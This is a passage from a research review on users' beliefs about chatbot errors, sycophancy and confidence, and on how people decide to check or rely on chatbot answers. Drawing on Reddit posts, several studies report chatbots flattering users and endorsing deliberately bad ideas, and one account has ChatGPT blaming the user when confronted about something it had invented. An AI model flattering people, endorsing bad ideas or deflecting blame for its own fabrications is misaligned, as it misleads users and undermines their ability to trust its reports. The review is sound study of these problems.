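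In the Searchlight survey, 51% of respondents chose the right meaning of hallucination but only 28% chose prediction as the way chatbots work, so at least 23% got the first question right and the second wrong. Some of them will have guessed, but many people seem to know that chatbots make things up without knowing how they work. Researchers who measured only beliefs about the mechanism would count these people as naive.

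### Where users expect errors

Beliefs about when errors are more likely appear in these studies mostly as by-products of other questions. The students in Shoufan and Esmaeil's study expected errors on unfamiliar topics, after long or vague prompts, and late in long conversations, and a few thought newer models hallucinate less. Each of these beliefs could help a user decide which answers to check. But the belief about prompts could also lead a student who has written a careful prompt to trust the answer without checking it.

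Participants in the German-language survey more often distinguished situations by what was at stake. One said that they trust ChatGPT completely when a wrong answer is acceptable, but only "70-80%" when the answer has to be correct. A quarter described checking answers according to the consequences of a mistake. Checking by stakes is sensible, but it isn't a belief about where the model errs, so a person who checks only important answers will accept unimportant ones whether they are right or wrong.

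The survey by Ryser and colleagues doesn't quite support its title. They describe participants' trust as calibrated because it varied with the context, but they didn't measure the accuracy of any answer that participants had received. Trust that varies with the stakes could still be too high or too low in every context.

One participant was more likely to check an answer the more harm an error could do, the less they could judge the answer from their own knowledge, and the more illogical it seemed. This comes fairly close to weighing the expected loss from an error against the effort of checking, but it leaves out which kinds of questions the model tends to get wrong.

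Users may also hold conditional beliefs that they never state. Some participants said they verify everything, yet accepted summaries uncritically. They seem to have assumed that a model can't make serious errors when it is given the source text. But one of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students found that a model's summary of a scientific paper included statistics and references that weren't in the paper.

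### Which errors users notice, and by what signs

People report only the errors they notice. Nearly a quarter of the students' 87 comments about kinds of hallucination concerned wrong or non-existent sources, and other invented information was the next most common kind. Shoufan and Esmaeil note that these errors may dominate because they are easy to check. A student can search for a reference in a minute, but may never discover a flaw in an explanation of an unfamiliar theory. From such experience, the student could conclude that chatbots are bad at references and good at theory, when the real difference is how easy the errors are to notice.

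App reviews have the same bias in a stronger form. *My AI is Lying to Me* (Massenon, Gambo and colleagues, 2025) collected 3 million reviews of 90 AI apps from 2022 to 2024 and used keywords to narrow them to about 20,000. An algorithm ranked these, and two researchers read 1,000 of them and confirmed 350 reports of hallucination. Of the confirmed reports, 38% concerned factual errors, 25% nonsensical or irrelevant output, and 15% invented information. Nonsensical or irrelevant output is easy to notice, so its high rank is weak evidence of how often it occurs.

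The often-quoted figure from this study, that 1.75% of the reviews flagged for AI errors report hallucinations, comes from dividing the 350 confirmed reports by all 20,000 filtered reviews. The researchers read only 1,000 of those reviews, so the figure doesn't measure how common such reports are. Reviews reporting hallucinations averaged 1.8 stars, compared with 3.5 for other reviews that mentioned AI features. But the algorithm that selected reviews for the researchers to read favoured low ratings and angry wording, so the study exaggerates the difference by an unknown amount.

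When students described how they spot a hallucination, slightly more than half of their 96 usable comments referred to an impression and the rest to some kind of check. The most common impression was that the answer was illogical, inconsistent or unexpected. In the German-language survey, 58% of the people who had experienced hallucinations said they recognised them by the poor quality of the content. Looking for these signs helps users catch nonsense but not a plausible invention, such as a made-up dissertation title that fits its supposed author, and it may lead them to reject a true answer because it is surprising.

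Some of the students' other cues for spotting errors contradict each other. Some students distrusted answers that were too long or detailed, while others distrusted answers that were too general. Together, these cues would cast doubt on much of what a chatbot writes. Several students knew that a model can sound convincing when it is wrong, which should make them less likely to treat confidence as a sign of accuracy. Others treated a lack of sources as a warning, which may be reasonable, but students who are reassured by the presence of sources will be vulnerable to invented ones.

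Whether the answer changes when a user asks the same question again is a better cue than most of these. One student reasoned that if it changes each time, the model is probably guessing. Comparing answers across chatbots would similarly have cast doubt on the invented titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation, since three chatbots gave three different ones. Agreement is much less informative, because a model can repeat the same mistake, and several models may have learned it from the same text.

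### What users say about checking

In the German-language survey, 38% said that they always verify what a chatbot tells them, 51% that they do so selectively and 11% that they never do. Ryser and colleagues cite an industry survey by EY in which only 27% of users in Germany verified AI-generated content. Part of the gap may come from differences in how the questions were worded. But Ryser and colleagues also recruited through their university's channels, LinkedIn and email, which probably attracted people interested in the subject. A larger sample doesn't correct for this self-selection, although they suggest that the sample's size and variety make it representative of people from similar backgrounds.

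People may also overstate how much they check. The students answered a university questionnaire in which they could be identified, and it asked about a practice that universities want them to adopt. The participants who claimed to verify everything but then described trusting summaries may have been thinking only of tasks where they do check.

Users verify answers with methods of very different quality. Of the students' comments about checking, 70% described comparing the answer with lecture slides, books or other outside sources, or running the code. The other 30% described going back to the same model, for example to ask for its source or how confident it was. A survey question about how often people verify answers would count both, although asking the model again may only produce more text from the process that made the error. Researchers would need the chat logs and the answers themselves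 to find out whether checks work, and none of these studies collected them.

### What users believe about sycophancy

For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied posts from the second half of 2025 on r/ChatGPT, a large Reddit forum. They searched for 73 terms taken from research papers, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments by 54,014 users, and read selected threads closely. Because they looked for posts about sycophancy, the study can't show how many users notice it. Their percentages for how common each theme was are rough at best, because they counted words to estimate them and their search terms included "letter" and "somewhat".

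The sign users mentioned most readily was flattery, such as an opening line that calls the question fantastic. Flattery is a weak cue to wrong answers, because a model can praise a question and then answer it correctly, or accept a false assumption without any praise. One user had learned to skip the compliments. That saves time but doesn't reduce the more harmful part of sycophancy, the model's agreement with the user.

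Other users ran small tests. One, who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up, proposed deliberately bad ideas and found that it supported them all. This is a good test because if a chatbot endorses bad ideas as readily as good ones, its endorsement doesn't show whether an idea is good. Some users asked the same question in different ways to see whether the answer followed their framing, and some compared ChatGPT's response with another model's or with a book.

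A few users came to believe that the model leans toward whatever answer the question implies, which matches what researchers have found. One user expected an alarming answer if they asked whether bananas are an allergen and mentioned feeling unwell after eating one, but a balanced answer if they asked about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas. Someone who holds this belief knows both when to be suspicious of an answer and how to reword the question.

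Users disagreed about the cause. Some blamed training on human ratings, some blamed the human-written text that models learn from, and many blamed a business decision to keep people engaged. Others held users responsible, because the model mirrors what they write or because their preferences shape its behaviour. What users blame may matter mostly because it affects what they do next. Someone who blames the company may change products, while someone who blames the prompt will rewrite it.

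About 8% of the discussions concerned custom instructions meant to make ChatGPT more critical, and several users reported that theirs worked, based on seeing more pushback. But a chatbot told to find fault may also find it in sound ideas, and a user who thinks the problem is solved may check its answers less carefully. Another user switched to Grok and was impressed when it called an offensive joke rude, but a blunt tone doesn't make a model's answers correct.

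Knowing about sycophancy doesn't always make people want less of it. Positive and negative sentiment each appeared in roughly a tenth of the discussions, and some people said the validation had helped them through trauma or isolation. They may not have been relying on the chatbot for accurate information, in which case accepting its praise doesn't fit the usual definition of overreliance.

Some users reported the opposite behaviour. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) uses the same Reddit data, so it isn't independent evidence, but it covers further complaints. One user reported that ChatGPT, when confronted about something it had made up, replied that the user had misunderstood. Another wrote that it kept defending wrong information and admitted the mistake only after the user had shared screenshots with Gemini, Google's chatbot, to verify that ChatGPT was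 wrong. A user who has learned only that chatbots give in too easily might take such persistence as a sign that the answer is right.

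## How well users judge when a model is right

Doubting a chatbot's answer helps only if the answer is wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones. They showed 301 people answers from three models, asked how likely each answer was to be right, and checked the ratings against which answers were correct. They scored the ratings for calibration and discrimination, and a person can do well on one and badly on the other.

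### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is about whether the ratings match the true rates. To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the ratings into bins, such as 60–69% and 70–79%, and compare the average rating in each bin with the share of those answers that were right:

ECE = sum over all bins of (share of ratings in the bin) × |average rating − share right|

Discrimination is the extent to which users rate right answers higher than wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC). Across all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer, AUC is the proportion in which the right answer has the higher rating, with ties counting as half. Random ratings give an AUC of about 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. AUC measures discrimination in ratings roughly as d' measures it in decisions to accept or reject.

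Suppose three users estimate the chance that each of ten answers is right, and seven of the answers are right. User D knows only the model's average accuracy, so he gives every answer 70%. User E gives 90% to six answers, five of which are right, and 60% to the other four, two of which are right. User F sorts the answers into the same two groups but gives 100% to the first and 90% to the second.

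| | ECE | AUC | Brier score | Wrong answers found by checking the four lowest-rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **User D** | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 1.2 on average |
| **User E** | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 2 |
| **User F** | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 2 |

In E's upper group, 83% of the answers are right, which is 7 points below the rating. In the lower group, 50% are right, which is 10 points below. Weighting these gaps by 0.6 and 0.4 gives an ECE of 0.08. E's seven right and three wrong answers form 21 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher rating in ten pairs and ties in nine. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 14.5/21, or 0.69.

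D is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which answers to check. F greatly overrates the model, but with time for only four checks would find as many errors as E. However, F may not think an answer rated 90% is worth checking at all. The Brier score penalises both faults. It is the average squared difference between the rating and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. A general belief about error can at best produce ratings like D's. To rate like E, a user needs conditional beliefs, cue beliefs or knowledge of the subject.

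Real ratings can look much like E's. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Ferrer et al. (2026) had language models grade students' answers and state their confidence in each grade. On one set of answers, GPT-OSS-120B had an ECE of 0.09 and an AUC of 0.69. Some papers, including *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), use "calibration" for what is called discrimination here.

### How people rate individual answers

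Steyvers and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects from school to professional level, and had GPT-4o mini answer short trivia questions. They first measured each model's confidence in its answers, which chatbot users don't normally see. For multiple choice, this was the probability the model gave to the letter of its answer. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

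The researchers then chose about 350 questions per model, spread across the levels of confidence, and had the model explain each answer. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations.

| | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's ratings |
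|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5, multiple choice** | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| **PaLM 2, multiple choice** | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| **GPT-4o mini, trivia** | 0.78 | 0.59 |

An AUC of 0.59 means that, given one right and one wrong answer, people rated the right one higher only about six times in ten. If the ratings follow bell curves, this corresponds to a d' of about 0.3. That is close to the 0.4 implied by Berger and colleagues' reanalysis, where the advice came mostly from other kinds of AI.

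People were also worse calibrated than the models, with an ECE of about 0.29 in the GPT-3.5 experiments, mostly because they overestimated how likely the answers were to be right. The choice of questions partly explains this result. Steyvers and colleagues included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone who had learned from ordinary use that chatbots are usually right would have looked overconfident. The discrimination result is more reliable because AUC doesn't depend on the share of answers that are right.

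People who thought they knew a subject weren't much better at judging when the model was right about it. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, participants who expected to get more than half of a topic's questions right had an AUC of 0.60 on that topic, compared with 0.58 for the others, which isn't evidence of a difference. But most participants had no real expertise, so specialists might do better.

In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" that the answer is, say, B. Each came in a long version, a short version and one with no reasoning, which for GPT-3.5 were typically 115, 34 and 9 words long. People gave higher ratings when the wording was surer and when the explanation was longer. The extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for those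 with no reasoning.

Participants therefore acted as if they held a cue belief that longer explanations accompany better answers, though nobody asked them about it. Explanation length was uninformative by design in this experiment, because the same answer appeared with explanations of every length. The wording was also uninformative, because the experimenters assigned it without regard to the model's confidence. This may be why people distinguished right answers from wrong ones even less well than in the first experiment.

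Steyvers and colleagues then used their existing ratings to examine what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They used two cut-offs to divide the model's confidence into low, medium and high, and kept only the ratings people gave after seeing the matching wording. For all three models, these ratings were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, although their calibration error was generally still larger than the models' own. This is good evidence that people can use wording that accurately conveys a model's confidence. It doesn't show how they would respond over weeks of using a chatbot, whether its hedges were always well placed or sometimes misplaced.

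These figures come from models dating from 2022 to 2024, so they are not estimates for current chatbots. People may now be better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Current models may express doubt more accurately, but their remaining errors may be harder to spot.

### How a belief about one question spreads to others

Users have no answer to inspect before they ask a question, so they must decide whether a model is worth asking based on how likely they believe it is to get that kind of question right. People often form such beliefs from a few earlier answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the step from one answer to expectations about other questions the "human generalization function".

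Vafa and colleagues asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a given question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 of these generalizations, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard tests. Most people didn't change their estimate when the questions were paired randomly, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to produce a change.

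People's generalizations followed a pattern. BERT, a small language model from 2018, was trained to predict from the text of two questions whether seeing a model's answer to the first would change people's estimate of how it would do on the second. It reached an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.69 for a simpler method that used only whether the first answer was right and whether both questions came from the same task. BERT predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. For example, people's expectations for a hard chemistry question hardly move when a model gets an easy question about colours right, but are more likely to change when it gets the easy question wrong.

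This way of reasoning works for judging people but can fail for language models. For example, Llama-2 70B correctly tracked which position one soccer player held after a series of swaps, but failed on an almost identical problem about another player. It also solved an economics problem and then got a simple arithmetic problem wrong. People who saw the first answer in each pair became more confident that the model would get the second right.

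Vafa and colleagues argue that such mistakes can make a more capable model less useful. A model's performance in practice depends on which questions people give it:

performance in use = sum over all questions of (share of use that goes to the question) × (1 if the model gets it right, 0 if not)

They imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem may assume it can do all mathematics and ask it all three kinds of question, while asking the first model only arithmetic. If the three kinds are equally common, the second model will get a third of its questions wrong, while the first will get none wrong.

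Whether that matters depends on how harmful a mistake is. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses none, the second model earns two points for every one the first earns. If a wrong answer loses five points instead, the second model loses three points for every one the first earns.

Vafa and colleagues compared eight language models using a score that rises when people expect a model to succeed on questions it gets right and to fail on questions it gets wrong. Expecting the failures counts for more when mistakes are more harmful. For a user who would use a model whenever it seemed more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.57, and the much weaker Alpaca 7B scored lowest, at 0.47. GPT-4 was still ahead when the user required 90%, but at 99% Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392, and GPT-4 lowest, at 0.379.

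That reversal is weaker evidence than the arithmetic example might suggest. The difference is small and rests on 500 sampled question pairs. The beliefs are BERT's predictions of what people would think after seeing a single answer, and nobody observed people choosing which questions to give a model. At the 99% setting, the score comes close to measuring how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong. If so, people would give either model a little over a 60% chance of being right on the questions it fails. The larger finding is that people predicted neither model's failures well.

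Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest in *Human Learning about AI* that this pattern arises because people assume that what is hard for a person is hard for an AI. Of 414 school mathematics problems, people solved 67% on average and ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82%. How hard people found a problem did not predict whether ChatGPT solved it, but participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on the harder problems. For every 10-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chances by about 3 points, roughly half as much as they did when predicting another person's performance. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

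The same habit can put people off a good system. Parents had rated most answers from one parenting-advice chatbot as highly useful. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents useless answers it had actually given, some of which missed the point in a way a person might. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for instance, an answer about where to install it is a more human mistake than one about baby food. The less human mistakes reduced people's belief in the chatbot's performance 80% more than the more human ones did, and people who saw them were less likely to later choose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles (39% against 49%).

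People also tend to expect an AI's abilities to be correlated. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that they kept this expectation even after seeing evidence against it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes a newer experiment that is closer to how people use one chatbot for everything. Its 240 participants used a single assistant for three tasks, with scripted answers that were right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. After every answer, participants learned whether it was right and estimated the chance that the next one would be right.

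People whose final estimate of the assistant's accuracy on one task was 10 points higher than someone else's started the next task with an estimate about 3 points higher. Someone who knows nothing about a new task can reasonably learn a little from how the same system did on the last one, so Biswas and colleagues seem too strict in treating any carry-over between unrelated tasks as irrational. Part of the relation may come from some people being more optimistic about AI throughout. But at least some of the carry-over looks genuine, because the order of the tasks was random and the assistant's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted people's next starting estimate when the analysis left out their stated beliefs.

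Within each task, people revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. They got feedback after every answer, which chatbot users rarely get. A user who carries a wrong expectation from one kind of task to another may therefore keep it for a long time.

People have conditional beliefs about language models, even if they rarely state them. Many of these beliefs seem to come from experience with other people, and they are useful only where a model's difficulties resemble a person's. For example, a colleague who doesn't know the title of a dissertation will usually say so, but a chatbot may invent one. The evidence that these beliefs are inaccurate comes mainly from older models such as ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama-2, and the beliefs may be more or less accurate for newer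 ones. People will probably keep generalizing from other people as models change.

### Whether a model's stated confidence helps

A user who can't judge an answer may ask the model how sure it is. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. More importantly, their stated confidence didn't fall enough on hard questions, which these averages don't show.

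Michael and colleagues had the models guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age the person had already reached, which let them vary difficulty while keeping everything else the same. The models also estimated how likely each guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and official life tables supplied the real probabilities. On average, the models gave a 34% chance of being within one year, when the true figure was 10%, and an 81% chance of being within 20 years, when the true figure was 92%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, did much better, with an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and true probability, compared with 0.48 for the other models.

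Newer models still differ widely in how well their stated confidence predicts whether they are right. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some could be answered only by someone who had been there, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest (best) Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would give 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models in the test. A user who has learned to trust one model's percentages can't safely assume that another model's are reliable, even if it comes from the same company.

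It also matters whether a model is asked for its confidence before or after it answers. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated its confidence on mathematics problems before and after solving them. Its stated confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.50 beforehand, no better than chance, and 0.79 afterwards. For factual recall, asking afterwards helped only modestly.

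Models also seem more confident in answers presented as their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open models the same answers, sometimes as the model's own and sometimes as the user's. The models' stated confidence averaged 16 to 27 points higher, depending on the measure, when an answer appeared as their own. A user could therefore get a less overconfident estimate by presenting the chatbot's answer as if the user had suggested it, though the researchers didn't test the large commercial models that most people use.

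A stated percentage may mostly reflect whether the model has settled on an answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that reasoning models' stated confidence was a better predictor of whether they would answer or abstain than of whether they were right in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test. Similarly, *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that smaller models, with 7 to 8 billion weights, had an internal signal of how likely they were to be right, but it was almost unrelated to the signal behind their stated confidence. Steyvers and colleagues' participants faced a similar problem, because the explanations they read didn't convey the confidence the models had.

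Even with a good confidence signal, avoiding errors can require users to reject many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews AUC values for models' confidence on realistic factual questions and finds that most lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In its simulation of a model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUC of 0.71, a user would have to reject 52% of the correct answers to bring the error rate among accepted answers down to 5%.

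### From a rating to a decision

In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose their own answer after rating the model's. They chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, the model was right only 39% of the time, so they had some sense of where it was weak. But their own answers were right even less often, at 33%. Matching the model's wording to its confidence improved their ratings of its answers but didn't make their own answers more accurate.

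The participants had no better answer of their own and no way to look one up, so they couldn't turn justified doubt into a better decision. Chatbot users can often check an answer they doubt. But *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), an experiment with difficult medical questions, found that showing people the model's uncertainty did not improve their accuracy. People who weren't shown it got 66% of the questions right, and people who saw it in one of three forms got 62% to 65%, with no significant differences. One participant who searched the web reported verifying carefully and being very confident in the final answers, but got half of them right.

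People who give the same rating can also have good reasons to decide differently, since a mistake may have much worse consequences for one than for another. Biswas and colleagues found that people let the AI answer more often when they thought it was more accurate, but less often when they were confident in their own ability. A study that only collects ratings can't show which users would have accepted the wrong answers, and an average rating can't show whether the users who rejected them had more accurate beliefs about where models fail.

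## Studies that measure beliefs and then observe reliance

Few studies have both asked people what they believe about a chatbot and recorded what they did with its right and wrong answers. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) did both in *The Decision to Verify*, and also tracked which web pages people opened before they decided. Their experiment is the most direct evidence so far, although it measured beliefs only after people had acted.

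### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions on facts that chatbots tend to get wrong because web sources conflict. One question was which non-primate animal was first shown to recognise itself in a mirror. The right answer was the bottlenose dolphin, from a 2001 study, but many sources name the Asian elephant, which passed the test in 2006.

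Each question came with an answer, including links, from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1. Every participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones, and the researchers randomised which questions were answered wrongly. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

After each question, participants rated their confidence, their familiarity with the topic, and how difficult they thought the question was for the chatbot. After all six questions, they rated their trust in chatbots and their familiarity with seven AI terms, a measure Yazan and colleagues call chatbot literacy.

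The table shows results from separate regressions for right and wrong chatbot answers. Each coefficient is the change in log-odds when a rating rises by one standard deviation or, in the last row, when the chatbot is warm instead of neutral. A coefficient of −1.83 lowers a 50% chance to about 14%. Estimates marked "n.s." have a p-value above 0.05.

| | Agreeing when the chatbot was right | Agreeing when the chatbot was wrong | Finding the right answer when the chatbot was wrong |
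|---|---|---|---|
| **Question seems hard for the chatbot** | −1.55 | −1.87 | +0.91 |
| **Trust in chatbots** | +0.54 | +0.71 | −0.37 |
| **Chatbot literacy** | −0.15 (n.s.) | −0.15 (n.s.) | +0.41 |
| **Familiarity with the topic** | +0.35 | +0.42 | −0.45 |
| **Confidence in own answer** | +0.06 (n.s.) | −0.29 | +0.38 |
| **Warm chatbot** | +0.66 (n.s.) | +0.72 | −0.29 (n.s.) |

If a belief made people selective, its coefficients in the first two columns would clearly differ, because the difference between them corresponds to the product term in the regression described earlier. Yazan and colleagues didn't test that difference, but in a rough check using their standard errors, none of the six differences was clearly larger than chance would produce.

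### The belief that a question is hard for the chatbot

Perceived difficulty had the strongest relation to agreement of any variable in the study, with a coefficient of −1.83 across all answers. People who thought a question was hard for the chatbot agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong. The coefficients for right and wrong answers differed by 0.32, which is about the standard error of that difference. On those questions, people therefore behaved like users who are suspicious of everything.

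Their suspicion also slightly lowered their overall accuracy (−0.17), even though half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. This is because rejecting a right answer guaranteed an error, while people who rejected a wrong answer still had to find the right one among the three remaining options.

Yazan and colleagues take this as a sign that people are worse than they expect at recognising when a chatbot is accurate. But the researchers randomised which answers were wrong, so a good sense of which questions were difficult couldn't have helped participants spot the errors.

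Some separate evidence suggests that participants judged difficulty poorly. One question asked in what year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. It was the hardest of the six questions for chatbots when the researchers were preparing the set. Participants' own accuracy was also lowest on it, yet they gave it an average difficulty rating of only 3.1 out of 7, almost the lowest of the six.

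A bigger problem is that participants rated difficulty only after choosing their own answer. Someone who found a page about the dolphins would reject "Asian elephants" and might then rate the question as hard for the chatbot. The coefficient of −1.83 probably mixes this reaction with any effect the belief had on the decision, and the two can't be separated in these data.

### Literacy and trust

Participants with higher chatbot literacy more often found the right answer when the chatbot was wrong (+0.41), and Yazan and colleagues call literacy a protective factor against overreliance. If overreliance means accepting wrong output, however, its relation to literacy was small and uncertain (−0.15, standard error 0.17). The estimate for accepting right output was the same. These estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit, but they provide no evidence that more literate participants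 were better at deciding when to follow the chatbot.

They seem to have been better at finding the right option after rejecting the chatbot's. Yazan and colleagues suggest that literacy helps people evaluate the sources they consult. Literacy could also be a sign of general knowledge or practice with computers, neither of which the regressions included.

The literacy score is weak evidence of what people believed. Participants rated how well they knew the terms generative AI, token, hallucination, large language model, transformer, retrieval-augmented generation and prompt. Yazan and colleagues adapted this list from a measure of web skills instead of using a validated AI literacy scale. Only "hallucination" names a failure, and a participant could know that word without knowing which questions lead to hallucinations.

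Many educators hope that literacy leads people to check more. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) bases its hypotheses on the idea that literacy redirects students' use of AI toward verification and critical evaluation rather than reducing it. In Yazan and colleagues' study, participants who scored higher on literacy were somewhat more likely to visit ordinary websites, but this could easily be chance (+0.58, p = 0.20).

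Trust worked in the opposite direction from perceived difficulty. People who trusted chatbots more agreed more with both right and wrong answers, and across all answers trust had almost no relation to accuracy (+0.06). This is consistent with trust mainly lowering people's threshold for accepting an answer. Yazan and colleagues call this prior trust, but they measured it at the end, after some participants had already caught the chatbot making mistakes.

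### Who checks, and whether checking helps

Most participants either always checked or never did. Of the 199, 82 visited at least one ordinary website for every question, 63 never visited one, and 54 visited one for only some questions. People were about as likely to visit a website when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong (0.02, p = 0.92). They were somewhat more likely to visit one for questions they rated as hard for the chatbot (+0.41), though here too the check may have caused the rating.

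Trust was by far the strongest predictor. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit ordinary websites (−2.72), somewhat less likely to consult other AI tools (−1.18), and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions (+0.99). Low trust may have led people to check, but checking may also have lowered trust, because people who looked things up could discover that the chatbot was often wrong.

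Participants' accounts of their own checking didn't match the logs well. In response to an open question at the end, 115 participants described checking answers under certain conditions, 33 said they always checked, and 51 didn't mention checking. But only 54 participants visited ordinary websites for some questions and not others, so more than half of the 115 must have visited them for all of the questions or none. Some of these people may still have varied their use of the chatbot or other AI tools. Only 33 participants reported always checking, although 82 did. Surveys that ask people how often they verify answers may therefore overestimate or underestimate checking.

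Yazan and colleagues count some of the people who checked everything as underreliant, because they preferred web search to the chatbot regardless of the question. That seems harsh, since looking up every answer is reasonable when the chatbot is wrong half the time. It becomes wasteful only if people keep doing it with a chatbot that is nearly always right.

Visiting more ordinary websites had no relation to accuracy (−0.03). This is partly because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict and took the wrong options from misleading search results. A person could search, find a page that agreed with the chatbot, and stop. Participants most often said they accepted an answer because sources agreed. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites earlier work that similarly found people responded more to whether a language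 model's responses were consistent than to whether they were correct.

Yazan and colleagues recommend checking one AI tool against another, but their follow-up analysis gives little support for this. People who generally consulted more AI sources were more accurate (+0.29), yet the same person did no better on questions where they consulted more AI sources than usual (0.00). The advantage seems to come from the kind of person who uses several AI tools, who may simply be better at searching.

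These findings come only from people who agreed to install a tracking extension, and most of those invited left the survey when they learned about it. The experiment also put a search button beside each chatbot answer. The self-selection and the button probably both led to more checking than usual.

### The effect of a warm style

The warm chatbot opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis, and offered to explore the topic further. Its answers were rewritten versions of the neutral chatbot's, so the two differed only in style. When the answer was wrong, participants agreed more with the warm chatbot (+0.72, p = 0.03), an effect that would raise a 50% chance of agreeing to 67%.

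Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect of warmth was significant only for wrong answers. But the estimate for right answers was nearly the same (+0.66, p = 0.057), so warmth appears to have made people more agreeable in general, if it had an effect at all. Across all answers, the estimate was smaller and not significant (+0.47, p = 0.08), and warmth didn't clearly change accuracy.

Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's tone when explaining how they decided. Four counted it against the chatbot and three in its favour. If warmth influenced the others, they either didn't notice or didn't think it worth mentioning, and a questionnaire about cue beliefs would not have detected its influence.

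### Beliefs about one's own ability

When people decide whether to follow a model, they also consider how likely they are to be right without it. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) tested whether people who overrate themselves take too little advice. Their 249 participants answered logic questions about short passages, saw an AI system's advice, and could then change their answers. The advice was right on four questions out of six. After the first six questions, participants estimated how many they had got right with the AI's help. The researchers then sorted them into three groups by the difference between their estimated and actual scores.

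| | Overestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Underestimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing** | 32% | 53% | 50% |
| **Switched to right advice when first wrong** | 27% | 58% | 65% |
| **Kept a right answer against wrong advice** | 27% | 41% | 67% |
| **Final accuracy** | 45% | 61% | 72% |

He and colleagues conclude that overestimating oneself leads to underreliance. The first two rows fit that conclusion, but the third doesn't. If overestimators had trusted themselves too much, they should have kept more of their right answers than underestimators did when the AI was wrong, but they kept far fewer.

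The way the groups were formed may explain the whole table. If every participant had guessed a score of four, those who scored two would count as overestimators and those who scored five as underestimators, although they all held the same belief about themselves. People with low scores will also switch to right advice and keep right answers less often, because those decisions make up the score. To test the belief itself, researchers would need to ask people to predict their score beforehand and compare the prediction with their results on a separate set of questions.

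The same problem affects the results of a tutorial that He and colleagues gave to half of the participants, which showed them the correct answers to four questions and explained their mistakes. Afterwards, overestimators judged their own performance more accurately, while underestimators relied on the AI less appropriately and scored lower. The tutorial may have caused these changes, but people selected for unusually low or high scores tend to score closer to the average the next time, even without a tutorial.

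### General knowledge of AI

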